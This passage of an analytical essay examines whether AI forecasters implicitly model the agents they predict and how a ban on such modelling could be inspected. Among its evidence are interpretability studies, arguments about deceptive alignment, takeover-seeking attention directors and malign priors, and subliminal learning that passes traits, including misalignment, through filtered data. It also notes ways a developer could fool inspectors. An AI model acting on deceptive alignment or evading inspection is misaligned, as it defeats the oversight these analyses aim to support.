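Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, intervened on Shai and colleagues' own network. An ordinary probe read the belief states almost perfectly, with an average squared error of about 0.0001, but changing the activations along the directions it found barely altered the network's predictions. Another probe, fitted with a penalty on large weights, had about 40 times the error, but changing the activations along its directions moved the predictions almost exactly as the theory required.

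The reason lies in how a probe sets its weights. For each independent direction in the activations, the weight is

w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between that direction and the target quantity, v is the variance along the direction, n is the number of examples and λ is the size of the penalty. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. Suppose the network uses a direction with v = 4 and c = 1, and ignores one with v = 0.0001 and c = 0.001. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so it relies mostly on the direction that the network ignores. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

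An inspector who used only the ordinary probe would have wrongly concluded that the network contained the belief states but did not use them. Emneby and colleagues recommend trying several penalties and choosing the one whose probe has the most faithful effect under intervention. A developer who wanted to show compliance with a ban would have a reason to choose the one with the least faithful effect, so the inspector should choose the probe.

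### A chess network that predicts a search

Chess offers a closer parallel to forecasting a powerful agent. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the strongest chess engine based on neural networks, normally chooses moves by tree search, which tries out moves and replies from the current position and visits the promising ones more often. A policy network suggests which moves to try first. Leela's developers train this network to predict, from the position alone, what share of its visits a search will give to each move. If a search gives a knight move 600 of its 800 visits, the network should give that move 75%.

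The policy network therefore forecasts the output of a reasoning process stronger than itself. It has to do so in one pass through 15 layers, without running a search. Researchers have studied a version that learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a chess network works out future moves or only recognises good positions. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

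Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes patching easy to interpret. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the run on the original position, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's square and the altered one, the largest reduction in log odds was only 0.55.

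They also examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. One head often moved information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Just one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network controls this transfer. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%.

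A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the result passes the check that the belief-state probe in X's experiment failed.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to the fifth and seventh moves. For the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth turn, the probe's accuracy was low but still better than on a random network. Cruz also studied 609 positions with two roughly equally good lines of play. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, so the network seems to compare alternatives. Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

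So far, the evidence that the network uses a prediction of its opponent's reply is weaker than the evidence that it uses predictions of its own later moves. When the reply landed on a square not shared with the other moves, patching that square had no significant direct effect, although probes detected some information about the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this may be because the reply was obvious in most of their puzzles.

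### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that this look-ahead does not always determine the forecast. They converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move had the highest probability after a middle layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and 23,601 that the network solved.

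The look-ahead itself worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square had a large effect, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

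The search that the network learns to predict does not make this mistake. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The network's outputs on these puzzles were therefore bad forecasts of the search, even though the network had already found the answer. Its preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games, where most sacrifices lose.

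This is a real example of a forecaster mispredicting a process while containing part of what the process does, which outside tests could only suggest. Someone who scored Leela only on the forgotten puzzles might conclude that it had not learned to look ahead. A ban based on accuracy would treat the original network more leniently than the one Sandmann and colleagues altered, although both look ahead. A developer could deliberately produce such a mismatch by training a forecaster's last layers to give bland answers and leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

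It is less clear whether Leela's partial model is of how the search behaves or of chess itself, where looking ahead helps any player. The list of primes raised the same difficulty. The three studies tested whether future moves affect the network's output, but not whether the network examines those moves in an order similar to the search's. The distinction matters little in chess, because almost everything the search does concerns the position on the board. But an AI company's system may have goals that nobody could infer from its task, and a forecaster could then understand the task perfectly without representing the system at all.

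Leela is a borderline case under the definition adopted earlier, which counts an approximate simulation as modelling. It follows a few lines of play for a few moves, while a search may examine many. It seems fair to call this a partial simulation of the search, but it covers very little of the search, and a rule that mentions simulation would have to specify how much is enough to count.

### Characters' beliefs in language models

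The hidden states in Shai and colleagues' processes are arbitrary, and Leela's look-ahead is about moves. Research on how language models follow stories is closer to the concern behind the ban, because it looks for representations of what somebody believes. Most of it uses false-belief tasks. For example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look, a reader has to keep Sally's outdated belief separate from where the marble actually is.

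*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct with stories in which two characters each fill a container and neither sees what the other does. In one story, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. The researchers patched in activations from another story, which had the characters in reverse order and different drinks, and whose answer was tea. When they patched the final position in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At that stage the model held something like a pointer to "the first drink mentioned", which it then used to retrieve the first drink from the story it was reading. Patching after layer 56 produced "tea", because the model had by then replaced the pointer with the drink itself. When a story says that one character can see the other,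 the model uses a similar pointer to add what the first character saw to that character's beliefs.

This is fairly strong evidence that the model works out who believes what by a systematic method. However, Prakash and colleagues tested only simple stories that the model already answered correctly, 80 in each experiment.

Other researchers have asked whether the method is specific to beliefs, and have found so far that most of it is not. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a small set of directions in the activations that held the colour without marking it as a belief. Changing the colour there altered answers about reality about as much as answers about Anna's belief. The model separated the two with a kind of switch, at the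 point where it read the question, that selected either Anna's view or the facts.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares false beliefs with outdated photographs and Python variables. A photograph of a food truck still shows the old street after the truck has moved, and a copied list in Python keeps its old values when the original changes. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same attention heads detected the mismatch in all three cases. Sahin and colleagues then took the change in activations that marks a photograph as outdated and added it while the model was reading about a character's belief. This shifted the log odds towards the other answer by 23.2, compared with 20.9 for the change taken from belief stories and 15.6 for the change taken from Python code.

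Under a definition based on what a part stands for when the forecaster uses it, general bookkeeping can count as a model of a mind, though a developer might argue otherwise. While the model reads about Sally, the general machinery represents Sally's belief and the answer depends on it, just as a blank form describes a particular person once someone fills it in. But the finding makes enforcement harder, because removing the heads that track false beliefs would probably also damage the model's ability to follow photographs and computer code. Sahin and colleagues add that they have not ruled out further machinery specific to beliefs.

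Language models' failures to track what others believe are as well documented as their successes. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models and found only 14 that responded reliably to what a character knew. The best were right 74.5% of the time, compared with about 82.7% for people. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Melanie Sclar and others in which accuracy on deliberately awkward stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. *Mechanist* (2026), which locates "belief heads" in small models, describes a model that correctly gives the location of a football final but fails once somebody in the text believes it is elsewhere.

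All these models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current forecaster can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, raises a more lasting worry for inspectors. It reports that a model's representation of a story's facts stays fairly stable when the wording changes, while its representation of a character's belief shifts even with changes that should not matter. A probe trained on one style of text might therefore miss the same belief in another, so an inspector should vary the wording before reporting that a forecaster has no such representation.

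These experiments also differ from the case that the ban is about. The characters are fictional, the text usually gives what they believe or saw, and the tasks don't require inferring what they want.

### Naming a fact that no document states

Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the basement example in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned language models on many documents that together implied a fact but never stated it. In one task, the documents gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning first.

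The distances correspond to the electricity bill and the hum in the floor, and the city to the basement. But this model went further than Yudkowsky's unlabelled substitute, because it could name the city and connect it to everything else it had learned about the place. It is hard to argue that such a model had only fitted a table of distances.

The ability was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated structures. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability grows with general capability, though two models are a small sample. Fine-tuned models sometimes succeeded where a model given the same examples in its prompt failed. An inspector who checks only what a forecaster can infer from its prompt could therefore miss what it inferred during training.

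The most direct consequence for a ban is that filtering the training data may not be enough. A developer might remove every document that names a certain AI system or describes its goals, but leave in the prices, news and software logs that the system helped to produce. *Connecting the Dots* shows that a model can still learn a fact after explicit statements of it are removed. Inferring an agent's goals this way should be harder than inferring a city's location, though, because many different goals can fit the same behaviour, while a set of distances fits almost only one location.

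### Signs that an implicit model has become explicit

An implicit model can come close to being an explicit one in several ways, and an inspector could check for each of them separately. For a forecaster of coding agents, the signs would be:

- Decodable: a probe can read the agent's goal from the activations, and cannot do so nearly as well from an untrained copy.
- Causally used: replacing the representation of one goal with that of another changes the forecast as the new goal would require.
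- Reusable: the same representation helps to answer questions that the forecaster did not train on, such as whether the agent will copy a database before changing it.
- Able to be run forward: the forecaster can work out the agent's next step, the step after that and so on, in a situation that has not occurred.
- Able to be stated: when asked, the forecaster can say what the agent is trying to do.

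The table applies these signs to the main studies, with the hidden state, future move, belief or fact in place of the goal.

| Study | Decodable | Causally used | Reusable | Run forward | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues: hidden states | Yes | Yes, as Emneby and colleagues later showed | Not tested | Not tested | No, the network outputs only symbols |
| Jenner and colleagues: Leela's third move | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Partly, along one line of play | No, the network has no language |
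| Cruz: Leela's later moves | Yes, but weakly for the seventh | Yes, in some kinds of position | Partly, since one head serves several future moves | Partly, along two lines of play | No |
| Sandmann and colleagues: forgotten puzzles | Yes | Yes, but later layers override it | Not tested | Partly | No |
| Prakash and colleagues: characters' beliefs | Yes | Yes | Partly, on a second set of stories | Not tested | Yes |
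| Steele and colleagues: belief and reality | Yes | Yes | Yes, for questions about reality | Not tested | Yes |
| Sahin and colleagues: outdated beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes, for photographs and code | Not tested | Yes |
| *Connecting the Dots*: unstated facts | Not tested | Not tested | Yes | Not tested | Yes |

The signs do not have to appear in this order. Leela uses a representation of future moves that it cannot describe, and the models in *Connecting the Dots* could state a fact that nobody had yet located inside them. A lookup table like Block's could output a description of a person's goals, if someone had written it in, and have none of the other signs on the list. A forecaster's ability to describe an agent is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a breach of the ban, although it is by far the easiest sign to check.

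Causal use should count the most. If the forecast depends on a decodable goal, the forecaster models the agent in the sense adopted earlier, whereas a goal that plays no part in the forecast is only a by-product. Reuse helps show whether the representation stands for a goal or only for a narrow rule, for the reason Whiten gave about chimpanzees. The ability to run forward is the sign most relevant to simulation, but it has the least evidence. Only the Leela studies bear on it, and they follow moves in a game with fixed rules.

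Finding these signs is stronger evidence than failing to find them. In each of these studies, the researchers knew the answer in advance, whether it was the hidden state of a process, the solution to a puzzle or the contents of a cup. Someone inspecting a forecaster of a real company's AI system will rarely know the answer, so a wrong guess about the goal can spoil this search as it can the outside tests. If the search fails, the inspector should list the goals, layers and probes it covered, so that others can judge how strong the evidence from that failure is.

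## When a forecast is dangerous whether or not it counts as modelling

Even if an inspector correctly finds that a forecaster has no model of any powerful agent, the forecaster might still do harm. The text it predicts could mislead or injure whoever uses it, regardless of how the forecaster arrived at that text. A goal-directed process could also arise inside the forecaster without representing any agent in the outside world.

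### Asking for better work than people produce

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could safely use a language model that only predicts. Such a model treats its prompt as evidence about the world. Given the opening of a document, it infers what sort of author probably wrote it and predicts how that author would continue.

A user who wants excellent work can give the model the opening of an excellent document, but the most likely author of such a document may be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of chess. In 1990, outstanding human players were the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a chess program.

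Bayes' rule shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a predictor estimates that AI systems write 5% of the papers in some field, and that one AI paper in 100 is outstanding, compared with one human paper in 10,000. Given that a paper is outstanding, the probability that an AI wrote it is

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 84%

The user asked only for quality and never mentioned AI, so a limit on questions about agents, like the one LawZero has considered, would not have stopped this request.

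If one in ten of those AI authors wants to deceive its readers, the predictor should give deceptive text a probability of about 8%. Hubinger and colleagues are most worried about requests for something people are very unlikely to achieve, such as a full solution to AI alignment by next year. The predictor may assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having published the "solution" to manipulate whoever reads the prediction than to people having found one. This can happen even if its training data contains no such AI, as long as it gives the existence of one some probability. The 

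probability of a hidden AI author rises as the achievement in the prompt becomes less likely.

A predictor far weaker than a superintelligence would get details wrong when predicting what the superintelligence would write, but Hubinger and colleagues think its best guess could still be dangerous. They compare the predictor to a human researcher who tries hard to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. Trusting that researcher's advice would be a mistake. The comparison is a good reason not to trust the predicted text, but it also suggests a limit on the harm, because the imitator has the superintelligence's aims but lacks its skill.

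A forecast of what a deceptive AI would write could mislead a reader whether or not the predictor models that AI. The predictor might work out what the AI wants its readers to believe, which involves representing the AI's goals and so counts as modelling under the definition adopted earlier. It might instead only continue a familiar pattern of manipulative writing, which does not count as modelling.

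In 2023 there was little direct evidence. Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 write a short article about the future of AI and then say who had written it. It answered "an AI writer", but gave the name "Sophia" when the question came at the beginning of the text. The model may have inferred the author from its own prose. But OpenAI had also fine-tuned it to follow instructions, which could have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. The researchers also got different outputs when they repeated the test later.

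Those samples are now mainly of historical interest, but one condition behind the worry has since been met. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models now write and filter training data for other models and judge their answers. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues is also better evidence that training text affects what kind of AI a model predicts. Neither result shows whether asking for outstanding work is enough to make a model predict a malign author.

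### Making an AI author less likely

Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies that change the prompt. A user could add evidence that advanced AI is rare, such as news that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories. In one of their scenarios, enough safety researchers survive a nuclear war to continue their work. The aim is only to predict what people would write in such a world.

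This has a limit because a user cannot guarantee that the observations they supply are genuine. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hidden superintelligence that already exists and would fake whatever the prompt describes. If the described events have a probability of 1 in 10,000 without it, the observations are about ten times as likely to be faked as genuine. Beyond a certain point, adding detail to the scenario to exclude AI therefore makes the problem worse.

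Training only on old data would reduce the starting probability of a hidden superintelligence, but it would also discard all recent information. A developer could instead remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict such text. But a few missed documents would undermine that lesson, and a malign AI could get people to write what it wanted.

Another approach is to divide a large project into many small predictions, each of something people could plausibly produce in a short time. The user cannot safely feed one result into the next request, because a year's research that appears overnight again suggests an AI author. But if each prediction independently has a 1% chance of imitating a deceptive AI, 100 predictions have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The combined risk grows more slowly if the predictions tend to be safe or unsafe together.

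Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking the model for the work of well-aligned AIs, but the user would need some idea of how to build a well-aligned AI. Asking the model which prompt to use raises the same doubt about who is answering. They think that accepting only machine-checkable proofs would exclude almost everything people want from a powerful AI, and that a checked output might still harm someone who read it.

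Their most practical advice is that users should ask only for what people could produce, and never for more than the model can deliver, since that adds risk without improving the answer. This suits ordinary forecasting well, because a request for tomorrow's share price does not presuppose any extraordinary achievement.

The form of a forecast also affects how dangerous it is. A probability in whole percentage points has only 101 possible values, or less than seven bits of information, so it can't contain a persuasive essay. But a number can still do harm. In an example from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a forecast that shares will fall causes a sell-off, which makes them fall. The thirty-day price formula could do the same if enough traders relied on it, even though nothing in it represents a trader.

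Forecast C, the next action of another AI system, is riskier because the output may be a command. Suppose a company saves time by running a coding agent's predicted commands before the agent issues them. If the forecaster wrongly predicts that the agent will delete a directory, the user loses the directory whether the prediction came from a tally or a detailed simulation.

### A goal of predicting well

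Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) argues that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think", contrary to people who propose such an AI as one that needs no goals. The AI has to choose which information to acquire and which methods to use, and those choices have to serve some purpose.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, turn this into an argument about AI systems that learn to imitate people, and call it the attention-director argument:

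1. Learned imitation is the prediction of what a person would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and think about.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to predict accurately.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to take complete control over humanity first, if possible, and use all available resources.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will realise this and do it.

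They do not dispute the first three premises. They argue that the fourth is most plausible for long-term goals, whereas predicting someone's next action is a very short-term goal.

Their main objection is to the fifth. An attention director needs some model of what its choices do, and two models fit its experience. In the simpler one, a choice affects only the current computation, which ends when the system makes its prediction. In the other, the choice also changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, and might affect the world through it. Engineers build computers so that running programs don't accidentally affect their surroundings, so the attention director will never have seen its choices do anything outside the computation before it finished. Since it has no evidence favouring the more complicated model, it should use the simpler one, and so have no reason to look for a way out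 of the computation.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the second model remains more complicated even if a good predictor of people already has a detailed picture of Earth, including its computers. A picture of what actually happens is not enough for choosing between actions. The attention director must also work out what would happen if it chose differently, which requires a rule for inserting a hypothetical choice into the picture. The physics of Earth doesn't supply that rule, so the second model has to add it.

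This argument is strong for a predictor that works in isolation and returns one answer, but much weaker for a forecaster that searches the web or runs code before answering. Such a forecaster's choices visibly affect outside systems during the computation, so the simpler model no longer fits its experience. The paper's more general reassurance also does not apply to forecasters of powerful agents. Cohen and Hutter reason that an accurate imitation of a human would not take total control of humanity because no human ever has, but an accurate imitation of a powerful agent might.

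A ban on modelling agents would not apply to an attention director, because an attention director does not represent anyone outside the forecaster. Even a system that predicted only the weather could contain an attention director.

### Finding a planner by searching for a predictor

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant warned about searching through a space that contains goal-directed reasoners. This kind of search is easiest to see in training. A training algorithm adjusts a network towards settings whose predictions fit the data. If the data come from an agent that plans, some of the settings that fit well will make the network plan too. The algorithm can arrive at one of them without any concept of a plan or an agent. The look-ahead inside Leela is a mild example.

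A network that can plan is not necessarily pursuing anything, as Cohen and Hutter argue in response to a similar argument that Yudkowsky posted in 2023. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of their effects, and returns a plan. It might work out which emails and payments would get computers manufactured, but nobody will manufacture them unless something sends the emails and makes the payments. A developer removes this protection by connecting the predictions to tools that carry them out, as in the example of the company that runs predicted commands.

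A planner with its own aim would be more worrying. It might predict accurately during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its aim, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner's only useful work during training would be to approve the predictions of whichever part did the imitating. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should replace the planner with something simpler or use its parameters for something else. They concede that this argument is not conclusive and depends partly on the network's design.

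### Agents inside a predictor that weighs every program

Paul Christiano's argument about the universal prior, from a 2016 blog post, begins with a predictor that has no concept of an agent. The predictor considers every computer program that could have generated its data. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with each extra bit of length, and these starting weights are the universal prior. It then discards programs that contradict the data and combines the predictions of the rest. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and Legg's short predictor, discussed earlier, is a related but more limited method.

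Some very short programs generate entire universes. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, mentions Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules about cells on a grid produce complex patterns. Goal-directed beings might evolve in some of these universes and realise that predictors elsewhere treat their universe as a hypothesis. They could make part of their universe reproduce the data that one such predictor receives. The program that generates their universe would go on predicting correctly and so keep its weight. At an important moment, the beings could change the output to influence whoever relied on the prediction.

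Whether this would work depends on the lengths of the programs. If an honest program for the data takes 1,000 bits and the one with the beings takes 990, the second starts with 1,024 (2^10) times the weight of the first. An honest program for a camera's images has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the camera is. Christiano thought that specifying the location took enough bits that the program with the beings could be shorter.

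Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings face the same difficulty of picking, from all the worlds worth influencing, the one that matches the data. A program that picked worlds directly from the same collection, without the beings, would be shorter and would contain nobody who could tamper with the output. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with the beings were the simpler explanation, we should believe that somebody is feeding us our observations.

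Nostalgebraist raises a different problem in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, so beings inside a program cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use an approximation, but a practical approximation has to favour fast programs, and a program that runs a universe whose inhabitants simulate other universes is extremely slow. A commenter replied that influence does not require a full simulation, since an expert can work out how to win a government's trust without building a copy of the government.

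Cole Wyeth was at first sceptical of Christiano's argument but partly accepts it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction does not assume that it runs on a computer inside the universe it predicts, so it assigns a low probability to its data coming from a decision-maker's sensors rather than from the inside of a star. A program containing beings who care only about influencing decision-makers would explain why the data come from such sensors, so it could be relatively short.

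Wyeth also lists many obstacles. The beings have to care a great deal about influencing other universes, and their own universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enough computing power for many simulations. Their program loses weight as time passes without any interference. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

A forecaster that does a limited amount of computation for each prediction does not pose this danger in practice, because it could not run a universe. The argument matters more for defining the ban. The predictor it describes, like Legg's, could run programs that contain agents even though its own code mentions none, so a rule that covers only parts designed to represent agents would permit it.

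### Taking on the traits of the system it predicts

The evidence is much better for a less exotic effect called subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. The researchers give a "teacher" language model some trait, often by instructing it that it loves owls. They ask it to continue lists of numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model but never receives the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, it tends to name owls more often than it did before fine-tuning.

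Feng and colleagues give an example from their own owl-loving teacher. It received 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and continued with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. A person who checked the training data would see nothing about owls.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues used 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When training could change all of the student's weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When training could make only a very restricted change to each block of weights, known as a rank-1 adapter, the figure was 87%. The restrictions therefore strengthened the hidden influence, though the researchers had asked whether they would limit it. More training data also strengthened it.

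Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe it, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions, if both started from the same weights. A linear approximation shows why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the outputs on the number task respond to changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference with a small step size η, the student's weights change by

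ηJᵀJΔ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative because it is a square.

Suppose the model has two weights, and a small training step towards loving owls raised the teacher's first weight by 3 units and its second by 1. Each unit of the first weight adds 3 to the preference for owls, and each unit of the second adds 1. The number task depends only on the sum of the weights, so the teacher's output is 4 higher than the student's. With η = 0.1, one step of training on numbers raises each of the student's weights by 0.4. Its preference for owls rises by 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.6, although the training data contained only numbers. A student that started from different weights might use these weights for other purposes, and the guarantee would not hold.

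Later experiments show that a shared starting point helps a lot but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many small models and counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every comparison student. In the Pythia family, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. The 19% rate was still far higher than chance would explain, and the largest rise was 61.1 points.

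Capabilities can also pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student was trained on the answers that a model better at counting letters gave to general instructions. The student gained 16.8 percentage points in letter-counting accuracy in one setup and 32.5 points in another, where it reached 59.8%. A student from a different model family gained almost nothing, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control, although direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

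*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a direction in its activations that has the same effect as the teacher's instructions, and that parts of this direction are specific to one model. Those parts would help little in predicting another model's outputs, which would explain the difference between families. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

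Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which misalignment passed from teacher to student. The student may also acquire more than one trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students of a teacher with a favourite colour also showed a stronger preference for similar colours.

This matters for forecast C because a developer who wants to predict a coding agent would naturally train a forecaster on the agent's logs, and might well build it from the same base model. The forecaster could then take on some of the agent's tendencies while learning to predict its commands. Removing every statement of the agent's goals from the logs would not reliably prevent this. The experiments did not test students that were told they were forecasting another system, and such a label might weaken the effect. But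 the students in the experiments, like the forecaster, were trained to predict the next piece of another system's output.

Even simple frequencies can transmit a trait. Tang and colleagues built lists in which each number appeared about as often as in the teacher's output but which were otherwise random. Training on these lists preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in four OLMo models. A ban would normally permit counting how often an agent produces each output, yet a forecaster trained on data with the same frequencies can acquire part of the agent's character.

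An inspector who looks for acquired traits should not rely on direct questions. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", the name of a model family, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and other everyday answers. They recommend measuring both kinds of answer. If the forecaster predicts coding agents, the inspector could also give it coding tasks and compare its conduct with that of an otherwise identical forecaster trained on a different agent's logs.

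### What a ban on explicit agent models would miss

A ban on explicit agent models would miss at least some cases of every danger in the table. A ban based on the definition adopted earlier, which covers goals or beliefs in any form as well as simulations, would catch more cases but still miss some.

| Danger | Covered by a ban on explicit agent models? | Covered by the definition adopted earlier? | Evidence so far |
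|---|---|---|---|
| Text that imitates a malign AI | Only if a separable part stands for that AI | Yes, if the text depends on the AI's goals; no, if it copies a pattern | A few GPT-3.5 samples that named an AI author |
| An attention director that seeks control | No | No, because it represents no outside agent | Theoretical argument only |
| A planner that training finds by search | Not if it is spread through the network | Yes, if it stands for the predicted agent | Look-ahead in Leela, but no sign of an aim of its own |
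| Agents inside programs that the predictor runs | No | Only if simulating any powerful agent counts, including one nobody meant to predict | Theoretical argument only |
| Traits acquired from the predicted system | No | No | Repeated experiments, mostly with harmless traits |

Acquired traits deserve the most attention for now, because researchers have repeatedly produced them with ordinary training methods. They are also the easiest of these dangers to reduce, because a developer usually knows which base model a forecaster started from and can often choose one from a different family than the agents it will predict.

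## Whether a forecast gives the predicted agent influence over the forecaster

A forecaster can pick up another system's traits without anyone intending it, but blackmail, one of the four original reasons for the ban, requires the predicted agent to choose to make a threat. The agent will usually do so only if it expects to gain. A distant agent's threat reaches the forecaster only through the forecaster's own prediction, so the agent's incentive depends on how closely that prediction follows its choices. How closely the prediction follows the agent's choices is a separate question from how accurate the forecaster is and whether it models the agent.

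### When a threat pays

Suppose a distant agent can adopt a policy of doing something terrible unless an AI on Earth does what it wants. Let p be the chance that the AI forecasts a threat if the agent's policy is to threaten, and q the chance that it forecasts one if the policy is not to. The agent gains G if the AI gives in. The policy costs the agent K, which includes any punishments it has to carry out. If the AI gives in to every threat it forecasts, the policy raises the agent's expected gain from qG to pG, so threatening pays if

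(p − q) × G > K

The difference p − q is the forecaster's sensitivity, meaning how much the forecast changes when the agent's actual policy changes. With G = 10 and K = 2, three forecasters give the agent very different incentives:

| Forecaster | p | q | (p − q) × G | Does threatening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-simulation of the agent | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.8 | Yes |
| Weak statistics | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | No |
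| Base rate for agents of this kind | Same as q | Same as p | 0 | No |

Threatening becomes worthwhile here when sensitivity exceeds K/G, or 0.2. Relying on weak statistics therefore doesn't protect an AI from an agent that has a lot to gain (high G) or gives up little by threatening (low K). If G were 100, the agent would gain 10 from threatening such an AI. An agent also gains more if it can use one policy against several AIs. Three AIs that all rely on weak statistics would yield 3 in total, which is enough if K is still 2 for the whole policy.

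A forecaster can be very accurate without giving the agent any influence over it. Suppose 99% of agents of some kind make threats, and the AI forecasts a threat from every one of them. It is right 99% of the time, but its forecast for each agent doesn't depend on what that agent chooses. Any one of these agents gets what it wants whether or not it threatens, so it would do better not to spend effort or resources on a threat. But a thousand copies of one agent, all choosing alike, could together shift the base rate if the AI includes them when calculating it.

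An inspector can measure sensitivity by building two versions of a weak agent that differ only in whether they threaten, then counting how often the forecaster predicts a threat from each. The measurement takes many trials. With 100 forecasts per version, rates of 55% and 45% leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the difference, so the true sensitivity could still be above 0.2. With 1,000 forecasts per version, the margin is about 4 points.

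Sensitivity can also be useful. Suppose a company gives a coding agent wider permissions if a forecaster predicts that it will ask before deleting files. If the permissions raise the agent's payoff by 10 and asking lowers it by 2, then by the same formula the agent has a reason to ask, provided the forecast follows its policy closely enough. If the forecaster used only a base rate, the agent would not have this reason.

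### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

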